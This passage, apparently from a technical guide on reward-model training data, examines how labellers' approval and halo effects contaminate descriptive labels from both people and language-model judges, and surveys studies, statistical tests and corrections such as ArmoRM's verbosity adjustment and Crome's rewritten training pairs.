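If the errors in the two averages were unrelated, the averages could correlate at no more than 0.92, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. The errors were therefore probably correlated. This could come from an honest mistake, since an annotator who misses a wrong fare will naturally think the answer is both correct and helpful. It could also come from a halo effect, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

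The result for verbosity is more encouraging, though a correlation of 0.06 doesn't rule out leakage. If longer answers tend to be more useful but annoyed labellers exaggerate length, the two effects can cancel out.

Selecting labellers or models by agreement can also remove a reasonable minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked a disputed Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8, while three language models marked it between 5.5 and 6. A model that gave the answer a mark similar to the first examiner's would agree less with the panel's average, so a developer who chose the model closest to that average would reject it.

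### Separate questions about help and harm

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Labellers checked each answer to a provocative question against 14 categories of harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for each criterion. Under these instructions, accurate steps for making methamphetamine count as both helpful and extremely harmful.

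Labellers agreed on 81.7% of the safety labels, 62.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of the harmlessness comparisons. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.22, assuming labellers always chose between two equally likely options. Labellers were much more consistent when they went through a list of specific harms than when they judged which response was less harmful.

Those figures alone can't show whether separating helpfulness from harmlessness raised agreement. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure and compared its agreement rates with the rate for one overall preference.

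| Question | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Which response is less harmful? | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Which response is better overall? | 61.7% | 0.23 |

A likely reason is that an overall preference forces labellers to weigh a complete but dangerous answer against a safe refusal, and people weigh these differently. But the better agreement doesn't show that labellers kept either quality out of their ranking for the other. The same person gave both rankings and could see the safety labels. The procedure also required every safe response to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness, which guarantees some agreement. Both rankings were also evaluations, so the experiment separated two kinds of approval but did not separate description from approval.

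Later projects kept the separation. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on two separate preferences did better than models trained on one, but the training method also changed. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to images, has guidelines that tell labellers to ignore safety and moral responsibility when they rate helpfulness. This instruction can define helpfulness, but Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with students suggests that people can't reliably set aside an influence they don't notice. The guidelines also say that a brief answer should not get a high helpfulness score, which makes length part of the criterion.

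### Ratings, comparisons and verdicts

In a comparison, a labeller's general sternness cancels out, because it affects both responses. Differences in how much the labeller likes the two responses don't cancel:

difference in labels = difference in quality + λ × difference in evaluation + noise

Suppose two answers about flights contain the same amount of moral advice, but a labeller likes one of them one standard deviation less. If λ is −0.6 and the noise variance is 0.25 for each answer, the labeller will say that the disliked answer contains more advice about 80% of the time. On a coarse rating scale, the same labeller might give both answers a 1. A descriptive comparison should therefore include the option "about the same", and ratings or yes/no questions are safer when many pairs are nearly equal. Comparisons also require the labeller to read two responses for one label.

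A developer may still want an overall verdict, because a measure of how much people liked each response makes it easier to test whether their evaluations have affected the labels. It is safest to get this verdict from a separate group of labellers. If the same labellers have to provide it, they should do so after all the descriptive questions, so that they haven't committed to a verdict while answering them. This is a weaker precaution, because they may still have formed one. When one labeller must answer several descriptive questions, changing the order between labellers prevents the same question from always influencing the others.

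Having more people label each response reduces only random error and the effect of personal dislikes, as described in the section on how evaluation enters the label. Three people with different views on flying are more useful for this than ten who share the same view.

### Training labellers

Training can make labellers apply a criterion in the same way. Psychologists who study job appraisal have tested frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn what each criterion covers, see examples of each level, rate practice cases, and find out how their ratings differ from experts'. *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled earlier experiments and found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. An updated meta-analysis, *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), put the improvement at 0.50. If accuracy follows a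 bell curve, an improvement of 0.50 makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

That is a substantial benefit, but the raters were judging people's performance at work, and "accurate" meant close to the experts' ratings. If the experts' ratings contain disapproval, labellers trained to match them will learn the disapproval as well as the criterion. For a descriptive label, the developer should justify the correct answer to each practice example by pointing to words in the response. The examples should include responses that have the unwelcome quality but that most people like, such as a cocktail recipe that ends with a kindly paragraph of moral advice.

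Warning labellers about the halo effect is a poor substitute for collecting labels one criterion at a time. They may respond by making their ratings of different criteria less alike, even where the qualities really do occur together.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can answer one question per request at little extra cost, and some researchers recommend this because people show a halo effect. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both this approach and asking about all the criteria at once. They gave three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human judgments. The models first judged each criterion in a separate request and, eight days later, judged all the criteria for a text in one request.

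| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with all criteria at once, in percentage points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same, without the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Answers that differed between the two arrangements | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Answers that differed when the models repeated a sample of the joint requests | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Cost of separate requests, relative to joint ones | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

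Only two of the 27 comparisons between the arrangements showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Luna and Gemini each improved by about six points on learner essays when they judged all criteria at once. Both models had marked these essays more harshly than people did, and they were less harsh when judging the criteria together, so the improvement may have little to do with telling the criteria apart.

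The arrangement did change many individual answers, by more than repeating the same request did. But the study measured accuracy as agreement with human judgments, which may contain a halo effect too. Annotators for HelpSteer2, one of the benchmarks, had rated all five attributes together, and a model with the same halo effect as the annotators would look accurate. The study therefore shows that separate requests don't usually improve agreement with people, but it doesn't show whether they reduce leakage. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because it found signs of a halo effect in language models' essay scores, though no worse than in the more susceptible human raters.

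Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a decision model of the kind discussed in the previous section. Jev answered everything for six cents, while the cheapest language model cost $1.84 with separate requests. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Several models from different companies therefore can't be treated as several independent labellers.

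A smaller study suggests that criteria scored together do influence one another. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a January draft, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had four models score one business venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, thirty times with each criterion on its own and thirty times with all ten together. The two methods gave significantly different scores in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and criterion, usually by less than ten points. Changing the order of the criteria also moved many scores, by up to 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 12 points for the much older GPT-4o mini. The study used only one venture and had no correct answers to compare against, so it can't show which scores were better.

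In the draft, Camuffo and colleagues also tested whether a famous name changes a model's judgment. They asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, and added a sentence naming a backer for one of them. Compared with naming one of the researchers, naming Peter Thiel raised the model's preference for the backed plan by 12.7 percentage points, and naming Elon Musk by 13.2. The researchers call this a halo effect, but the shift may also be sensible, because a famous investor's support can make a business more likely to succeed. The test used only one pair of plans and didn't ask the model to describe them, for example by saying how many products each mentioned.

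Even so, a developer loses nothing by removing names that the criterion doesn't need, including the name of the model that wrote the response. The labelling prompt shouldn't give the labeller a role either. When the same researchers asked for an environmental activist's view of the two plans instead of an investor's, the result changed by 69 points.

The answer format needs testing too. When GPT-4o mini had to answer yes or no, it almost always rejected the statement that one plan was better, but on a five-point scale it leaned towards accepting the statement. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) points out that researchers rarely test the design of a numerical scale separately from the rest of the prompt.

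### A sample protocol

Suppose a developer wants to label 2,000 responses, two to each of 1,000 prompts, for unrequested moral advice. The previous section divided this quality into three questions, two about the response and one about whether the user asked for a moral opinion. Labellers can answer the last question from the prompt alone, so their opinion of the response can't affect the answer.

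| Step | Calculation | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Try out the two response questions and revise the guidelines | 100 responses × 2 questions × 10 labellers | 2,000 |
| Train labellers on cases with settled answers | 60 labellers × 20 responses | 1,200 |
| Label the responses, one question per labeller | 2,000 responses × 2 questions × 3 labellers | 12,000 |
| Label the prompts alone | 1,000 prompts × 3 labellers | 3,000 |
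| Have other people give an overall verdict | 500 responses × 5 labellers | 2,500 |
| Have other people answer both response questions together | 200 responses × 2 questions × 3 labellers | 1,200 |
| Total | | 21,900 |

The numbers are illustrative, and a developer should adjust them to the disagreement found in the trial. In the main step, assigning responses to labellers at random prevents one stern labeller from seeing all the responses from one model. The developer should keep every individual answer, including those that disagree with others.

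Counting labels understates the work involved. If three people answered all three questions and gave a verdict on every response, the developer would get 24,000 labels from 6,000 readings. The protocol needs 18,300 readings of responses because most labellers answer only one question per reading. At a minute per reading, that is about 305 hours instead of 100, plus the time to read the prompts.

The last step in the table may reduce the repeated reading in later rounds. If labellers give nearly the same answers to the two questions together as they did separately, and the answers are no more strongly correlated, the developer can combine the questions so that labellers read each response only once. If the answers differ, the developer should keep the questions separate and label fewer responses. With a language model as the labeller, separate requests would probably less than double the bill,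 so there is little reason to combine the questions.

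## Testing the labels for evaluation

Labellers who share a dislike will tend to agree, so high agreement can't show that their labels are free of evaluation. In the equation L = q + λe + noise, the developer has to find out whether λ, the weight of the labeller's evaluation, is close to zero. The most direct way is to change labellers' opinion of a response while keeping the described quality the same, and see whether the labels change. A developer who can't do that can look for traces of evaluation in existing labels, but these are harder to interpret.

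### Showing a response with the wrong prompt

In a mismatch test, labellers see some responses next to prompts that the responses don't answer. The flight answer is useless as a reply to a question about cocktails, but it still contains three fares and the word "responsible". If labellers describe its contents differently with the wrong prompt, their low opinion of it has probably influenced their labels.

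Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used mismatched responses to check that crowdworkers were paying attention, but the results also test the labels. The workers looked for ten kinds of fault in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, most of them written by four language models. In some pairs, one response came from the same model but answered a different prompt.

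Workers marked the mismatched responses as less relevant and less faithful to the request, as they should have. They didn't mark them as more repetitive. But they did mark them more often as factually wrong and as contradicting themselves, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The instructions had told workers to judge facts "regardless of what the request said", and had explained that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. So a clear instruction to keep the criteria apart didn't fully work. (Hosking and colleagues plot these gaps without giving figures.)

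Workers may have been right to mark some of the extra factual errors. "It holds 1.7 litres" may be true of the kettle it describes but false of the toaster in the new prompt, so a careful reader would mark it as wrong. The result for self-contradiction is harder to explain this way, because whether a response contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. A developer can reduce this kind of factual error by choosing responses that name whatever they describe.

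The test also works only for criteria that don't mention the prompt. Of the questions that replaced "preachy", it works for "Does the response call something the user might do right, wrong, responsible or selfish?" but not for "Does the response tell the user to do or consider something that the request did not mention?", because the correct answer to the second can change with the prompt.

Small tests will miss small effects. If labellers answer yes for about 10% of responses, and the developer has one label for each of 200 responses in each condition, chance alone can produce a gap of 6 percentage points. Irrelevant answers are also much worse than most responses in a real dataset, so the test can show that labellers' opinions of a response affect their labels, but not how large the effect is in ordinary use.

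### Changing one thing about the response

A developer can also vary something that shouldn't affect the label. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had five language models write in different tones. One instruction asked for cautious, defensive and uncertain answers, and another for authoritative and persuasive ones. Crowdworkers who didn't see these instructions then checked the answers for errors.

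The instructions could have changed the number of real errors as well as the tone, so the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. The table shows the results for factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Responses crowdworkers marked as wrong | Responses the researchers marked as wrong | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
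| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The authoritative responses contained the most errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The cautious responses were more accurate, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. A developer who had only the crowdworkers' labels would have concluded the opposite. The pattern was the same for misrepresenting the request. Crowdworkers marked 2.6% of the authoritative responses as doing this, while the researchers marked 19.3%. Whether the vocabulary was simple or complex made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

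The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five versions of the instructions, each of the researchers' rates in the table rests on only about 7 to 15 faulty responses. The researchers also expected a particular result, and would have been able to tell from a response's tone which version they were reading.

The experiment shows that tone affected the labels, but it doesn't show that the workers' approval of a response did. Workers may have taken a confident tone as a sign of accuracy without liking the response any better.

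To test for approval, a developer can write matched pairs, in which two responses differ, as far as can be managed, in one quality only. For example, two flight answers might end with the same two sentences about emissions, but one opens politely and the other with a rude remark about the question. Different groups of labellers rate the amount of moral advice in each version from 0 to 4, and a separate panel says how much it likes each one. Suppose the rude versions average 1.9 for moral advice and the polite ones 1.3, and the panel likes the polite ones 1.2 standard deviations more. Then

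λ = (1.3 − 1.9) / 1.2 = −0.5

With 100 pairs, one label for each version and a noise variance of 0.25, this estimate's margin of error is about ±0.12. The estimate is valid only if rudeness affects the label solely through approval. The developer should therefore use several kinds of change, such as a rude opening in some pairs and clumsy writing in others, and check that they give similar values of λ. Even then, the test can detect only the influences that the developer thought to vary.

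### Why assertiveness and quality go together

Hosking and colleagues also had one group of workers rate how assertive each response was and another group rate its overall quality. The quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the assertiveness ratings and 0.53 with the complexity ratings.

The correlation doesn't establish that assertive wording makes people think better of a response. Good responses may sound assertive because they have something definite to say. Workers who thought a response was good may also have been more willing to call it assertive. The question they were asked, "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", makes this second explanation more likely, because "persuasive" is a compliment.

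Deliberately changing the tone should help, because the researchers chose the tone before anyone judged the response. The cautious versions received the lowest quality ratings, but the cautious instruction also raised the share of responses that refused to answer from 3.5% to 24%, and people had good reason to dislike refusals. A better test would be to write the same facts by hand in both assertive and hesitant sentences.

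### Predicting labels from measured features

If rewriting responses is too expensive, a developer can use regression to estimate how much the label changes with each measurable feature when the others stay the same. A label for accuracy should depend on accuracy, so any additional effect of length or formatting would be suspicious.

Chen and colleagues did this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. After each conversation, people also rated their favourite opening response on seven qualities. For each quality, the researchers built a measure that a computer could calculate from the text, and they added five other features, such as length and the number of lists and headings.

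| Quality people rated | Text measure built for it | Coefficient | Strongest predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and coherent | Few cut-off endings or repeated phrases | 0.09 | The same measure | 0.09 |
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 | Length | 0.09 |
| Covers several viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 | Length | 0.09 |
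| Creative | Varied vocabulary | 0.01 | Lists and headings | 0.06 |
| Helpful | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 | Lists and headings | 0.07 |
| Safe | Phrases expressing caution | −0.01 | Few cut-off endings or repeated phrases | 0.04 |
| Reflects the user's values | Similarity to the user's self-description | 0.02 | Refusals and disclaimers | −0.04 |

A coefficient of 0.09 means that when a response was one standard deviation longer relative to the alternatives, people rated it 0.09 standard deviations higher for being factual and informative. When the researchers used the chosen response's features without comparing them to those of the alternatives, the coefficient for length rose to 0.16 and the one for numbers and capitalised words fell to 0.00.

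These results don't show that people mistake length for accuracy. A wrong fare contains as many digits as a correct one, so the text measure can barely distinguish true responses from false ones. People also rated "factual and informative" as a single quality, and longer responses may be more informative. They rated only responses they had already chosen, and most of those ratings were high, which leaves little variation to explain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked how well their measures captured the intended qualities.

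A poor measure can make clean labels look contaminated. Suppose the labels record the true quality perfectly, so λ is zero. The developer's measure of the quality contains equal amounts of signal and error, and the true quality has a correlation of 0.5 with how much an independent panel likes the response. If the quality and the panel's score each have a variance of 1, the regression gives

label = 0.43 × measure + 0.29 × panel score

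The panel's score appears to affect the label only because it contains information about the quality that the measure missed. If the measure were perfect, the score's coefficient would be zero.

It is therefore best to start with a quality that a computer can measure exactly, such as length. A developer can ask labellers how long each response is, then predict their answers from the word count and the panel's score. If labellers rate responses the panel dislikes as longer than others with the same word count, evaluation is affecting their answers about something they can plainly see. This test doesn't give the value of λ for moral advice, but it is an easy way to detect a problem with the labellers or the instructions.

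### Correlations between criteria

A developer with labels on several criteria can check how strongly they correlate. A high correlation, such as the one between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, may come from labellers' overall evaluations of the responses, but the qualities may also really occur together, because a capable model can be better than a weak one at almost everything.

Chen and colleagues averaged people's ratings of each of the 21 models on the seven qualities in PRISM, and the correlations between the qualities averaged 0.92. They call what the seven averages share "common perceived quality". It could be a halo effect, a real difference in ability between the models, or both.

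The labels also contained information specific to each quality. People who had said that a quality was especially important to them gave higher ratings to models that others had rated highly for that quality. The coefficient for this effect averaged 0.93, but fell to −0.06 when the researchers paired each person's priorities with ratings of a different quality. After they removed the perceived overall quality that the ratings had in common, an effect of 0.29 remained (standard error 0.08). So people may be able to distinguish criteria even when ratings on them are very highly correlated, although the specific information may be much weaker than the general impression.

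### Removing an independent overall score

A partial correlation estimates how closely two criteria are related after allowing for a third measurement, such as an overall verdict. The verdict should come from people who didn't label the criteria. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from workers who had just checked responses for faults and from workers who hadn't. Nearly every kind of fault correlated more strongly with the scores of the workers who had checked for it.

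The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that looking for certain faults makes people weigh them more heavily in their verdict. But those workers had also marked the faults themselves, so one bad impression could have affected both answers without any priming. An independent panel avoids both problems.

Suppose labels for accuracy and completeness correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with the panel's overall score. The partial correlation is

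(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.11 / 0.51 = 0.22

Most of the original relationship between the two criteria has disappeared. With 200 responses, the 95% confidence interval for what remains is about 0.08 to 0.34.

A developer might read the drop from 0.60 to 0.22 as the size of the halo effect, but it could also come from people liking responses that are both accurate and complete. The panel's score would then be a result of the two qualities, and removing it would remove part of a real connection. It can even create a connection where none exists. If accuracy and completeness are unrelated, but each correlates at 0.60 with the panel's score, the partial correlation is

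(0 − 0.36) / 0.64 = −0.56

This happens because, when people like two responses equally, the less accurate one must be better in some other way, such as being more complete.

The remaining partial correlation of 0.22 may not be real either. If the panel's average score has a reliability of 0.80, random error accounts for a fifth of its variance. Correcting for this changes the 0.49 in the calculation to 0.49 / 0.80, or 0.61, and reduces the partial correlation to roughly zero. More panel members would reduce the random error, but wouldn't show whether approval caused the labels or resulted from the qualities.

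If the same person labelled both criteria, their dislike of a response can also make the two labels correlate. Adjusting for the panel's score won't remove that correlation, because the panel doesn't share the dislike.

### Halo in language models' scores

Another way to look for a halo effect is to predict each score and study the errors. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study from August 2026, used a statistical model that predicts a score from how good the essay is, how strict the judge is and how hard the criterion is. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge's residuals for grammar and argument tend to be high on the same essays, something beyond the essays' general quality is raising both scores. The average correlation between the residuals for different criteria is called residual halo.

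Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five criteria. Their residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The study compared them with trained human raters of two sets of English essays, whose residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 for one set and 0.26 for the other. At first this suggested that language models might be somewhat worse than people.

But the models and people had scored different essays on different criteria. So the study had language models score the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and analysed all the scores together.

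| Essays | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No language model had more residual halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters of the same essays, and most had less than either rater. The study still leaves the question open, because this comparison was added only after the first result was known.

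The human raters' figures had also risen, from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, although their essay scores hadn't changed. The only change was that the statistical model now included the language models' scores. A residual halo of 0.30 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a developer can compare labellers only if they scored the same responses on the same criteria and their scores were analysed together.

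The measure can still be useful within a single analysis. In the study, six inexpensive models scored 125 of the Brazilian essays, first giving all five scores in one answer and then giving each score in response to a separate request. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 with separate requests, with drops in five of the six models. This supports collecting labels one criterion at a time, a method Rao and Callison-Burch had tested only for its effect on agreement with people. Some of the drop may be due to chance. When a model gives five scores in one answer, random variation can raise them all together, whereas separate answers vary independently. Separate requests would therefore lower the correlation between scores even if approval affected each score as much as before.

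A developer should repeat these tests whenever the labelling model changes. In the same study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five version changes the study examined. This check finds changes in strictness, so the developer still has to test separately for changes in λ.

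### Repeating the question

If a labeller gives the same response very different labels on two occasions, at least one label is unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in two public datasets. They argue that many ratings don't reflect a real preference, because people either have no opinion or make one up when asked.

In PRISM, the first dataset, some people rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of these ratings (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

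The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 differences came from people with no real preference, and 14 from people who had weighed good and bad points differently each time. They based this mainly on the content, reasoning that a greeting gives people little to prefer, while a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive. This is reasonable, but nobody asked the people why they had changed their ratings.

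The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful requests to a language model are. It has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared requests with similar meanings. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But another pair was about reverse-engineering an app, and only one version ruled out exploiting it, so some of the differences in ratings may have been sensible.

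People who were more inconsistent than the median rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than more consistent people did. When the researchers filtered out highly inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. That percentage depends on how many people the filter removed, and the main text doesn't give the cut-off.

This shows that the choice of labellers can change many labels, but not that the new labels are better. Someone who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may favour people who rate almost everything as very harmful. That could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

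For a developer looking for evaluation, a more serious limit is that repetition doesn't reveal a labeller's lasting dislikes. A labeller who dislikes moral advice may call the flight answer preachy every time. A lasting dislike makes one labeller's labels more consistent, just as a shared one makes labellers agree more, so a developer who keeps only the most consistent labellers may end up with more evaluation in the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about the word "helpful". One person may always take it to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass a consistency check.

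### Rewording the question

Changing a question's wording can reveal a consistent evaluation in the labels. The developer asks one group of labellers about a quality in flattering terms and another group about the same quality in unflattering terms. If the two wordings pull the labels in opposite directions, the gap between the groups' labels will depend on how much people like the response.

Suppose labellers rate length using the words "thorough" and "long-winded", with λ again at 0.5 and −0.8. If people like a response one standard deviation more than average, approval widens the gap between its two ratings by 1.3 points, even though both ratings describe the same text. The developer can calculate the gap for each response and check whether it rises with an independent panel's score.

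The same method can compare a neutral question with a thick term such as "preachy". A gap between the answers that varies with the panel's score shows that evaluation affects the two wordings differently, unless the questions pick out slightly different things, as "thorough" and "long-winded" do. In that case, the gap may vary with the score because people like one of those things more than the other. If there is no such gap, λ may still be nonzero for both wordings, because approval may affect them equally.

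### Choosing tests

A developer who has followed the sample protocol in the previous section already has verdicts from an independent panel, so regression and partial correlation take almost no extra work and are a good way to find suspicious criteria. Matched pairs take more work but come closest to measuring λ, so it makes sense to save them for the criteria that matter most or look worst in the easier tests. The costs below are rough figures for testing one criterion on 200 responses, with three labellers per response.

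| Test | Extra cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Show responses with the wrong prompt | 600 labels | Doesn't suit criteria that depend on the prompt; some statements become false in their new setting |
| Write matched pairs | 100 pairs to write, 600 labels and a panel to say how much it likes each version | Finds only the influences that the developer varies; may confuse trust in a cue with approval |
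| Predict labels from measured features | A good measure of the quality | A poor measure makes clean labels look contaminated |
| Correlate criteria after removing the panel's score | None, if the panel has scored the responses | Can remove a real connection or create a false one |
| Compare residual halo | At least three criteria for every response, from every labeller under comparison | Figures from separate analyses aren't comparable; a real connection can look like halo |
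| Repeat the question | 600 labels from the original labellers | Misses any evaluation that stays the same |
| Reword the question | 600 labels for each new wording | Misses evaluation that affects both wordings equally; the wordings may differ in meaning |

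## Training the model to separate the quality from approval

A developer who finds that labellers' evaluations have influenced the labels can collect new labels or try to keep the reward model from learning those evaluations. The second option is usually cheaper, but it works only if the developer has some evidence about which part of a label comes from approval. The corrections below differ in how the developer gets that evidence.

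### What contaminated heads share

ArmoRM kept its shared network frozen and fitted each attribute head as a list of weights, one for each number the network produces. With squared error, the weights that best fit a sum of several quantities are the sum of the weights that best fit each quantity alone. The weights fitted to L = q + λe + noise are therefore

w = w_q + λw_e + w_noise

Here w_q would come from perfect labels for the quality, w_e from labels for the evaluation, and w_noise from fitting the labellers' random errors. Every head contains the same w_e, multiplied by its own λ. If λ is 0.5 for "insightful" and −0.6 for "preachy", a politer opening can raise the first score and lower the second, even though the ideas and moral advice are the same. With a hundred times as many labels, w_noise shrinks to about a tenth, but λw_e doesn't shrink.

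If developers also train the network, the equation is no longer exact, but the heads' predictions still move towards the average label, which includes the shared evaluation. Training on preferences at the same time, as Zhang and colleagues do, pushes the network further towards representing what people like.

Labels can also be bad for only one quality. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) examines reward models that score videos on several qualities. For each training example, it calculates self-influence, which is roughly how much training on the example changes the model's error on that same example. A high value often means a doubtful label. Examples with high self-influence for one quality often had low self-influence for another, and a single total across qualities hid many of these examples. Developers should therefore look for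 bad labels for each quality separately. But this method finds unusual labels, so it will miss a dislike that all labellers share.

### Subtracting an overall rating

The oldest correction comes from research on job appraisal. In 1980 Frank Landy and colleagues proposed taking out of each specific rating whatever a general rating of the person predicts. Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982), in *Statistical control of halo*, defended the method against three critics. Applied to responses, it gives

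corrected label = label − b × overall rating

where b is the slope of the line that best predicts the label from the overall rating. If approval is unrelated to the quality, b equals λ and the subtraction removes the leakage exactly.

The method fails when people like responses because they have the quality. For example, suppose four answers about fares have correct accuracy labels, and their overall ratings depend on both accuracy and politeness. The best-fit line from ratings to labels predicts a label of 0.5 + 0.4 × (rating − 2.5).

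| Answer | Accuracy label | Overall rating | Label predicted from the rating | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Correct and rude | 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Wrong and polite | 0 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Wrong and rude | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

After the correction, the wrong and rude answer has a higher accuracy label than the correct and polite one. The average gap between correct and wrong answers has fallen from 1 to 0.2, and politeness, which had no effect before, lowers the label by 0.4.

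Kevin Murphy made this objection in *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982). He argued that the method treats any connection between a specific rating and the overall judgment as the rater's error, so it inevitably removes some true differences. *Control of Halo Error. A Multiple Regression Approach* (1985) agrees that true differences may be lost, and proposes treating halo as a suppressor variable, which improves a prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another predictor.

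A developer could apply that idea by checking a few hundred responses against a fare table, then using regression to predict the checked results from the ordinary label and the overall rating. The regression weights determine how much of the rating to subtract. For the four answers above, the label would get a weight of 1 and the rating a weight of 0, so the perfect labels would not change.

For qualities with no fare table, the developer can estimate λ from matched pairs. In the earlier example with polite and rude openings, λ was −0.5. Subtracting −0.5 times the panel's score closes the gap of 0.6 between the two versions. This preserves real connections between advice and approval, because both versions contained the same advice. Subtracting the panel's score can remove only the approval that labellers share with the panel. Averaging labels reduces the effect of each labeller's personal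 approval, and an aggregation model such as Ito and Kashima's may also reduce it.

### ArmoRM's correction for verbosity

Wang and colleagues corrected the scores of the finished heads instead of the labels. They adjusted each of ArmoRM's scores by

adjusted score = score − c × verbosity score

and chose a separate c for each head, so that the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. They needed this step because the network that weights the heads can't give any of them a negative weight. Without it, the total would have inherited the preference for long answers.

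For example, if a head has an ordinary correlation of 0.6 with verbosity and the two scores have the same standard deviation, c is about 0.6. A response two standard deviations more verbose than average then loses about 1.2 standard deviations from its score on that head.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its network. That gain reflects the separate heads, the weighting and the correction together, so it doesn't measure how well the correction alone worked.

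The correction has the same weakness as subtracting an overall rating. Some questions need long answers, and a completeness head that has no correlation with verbosity will undervalue those answers. The correlation can also be zero across a whole dataset but positive for recipes and negative for yes/no questions.

The verbosity head's score may also partly reflect approval, since "verbose" is usually a criticism. Suppose the head has learned length − 0.3e, where e is approval. Subtracting 0.6 times its score from the other heads removes 0.6 times length but adds 0.18e, so the corrected heads favour well-liked responses more than before. A developer who wants to remove the effect of length can avoid this by using the word count instead of the verbosity score.

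### Training on rewritten responses

A reward model can also learn from examples that change one thing at a time. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed a method called Crome that has a language model write these examples. They started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the writer:

1. Gemini lists five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
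2. For each attribute, it rewrites a rejected answer to improve that attribute alone, or a preferred answer to make it worse. The better version counts as preferred.
3. The researchers place two answers beside an unrelated prompt and label them a tie, since neither answers it.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. The final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

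Pairs with a preferred answer use the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section. For a tie, where Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is the average of the losses for choosing each answer. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. When they differ by 0.8, it is (0.37 + 1.17) / 2, or 0.77, so training pushes the scores together.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices for Bradley-Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other prompts. The test pairs in reWordBench contain changes that mostly preserve their meaning, such as paraphrases, typing errors and stray quotation marks.

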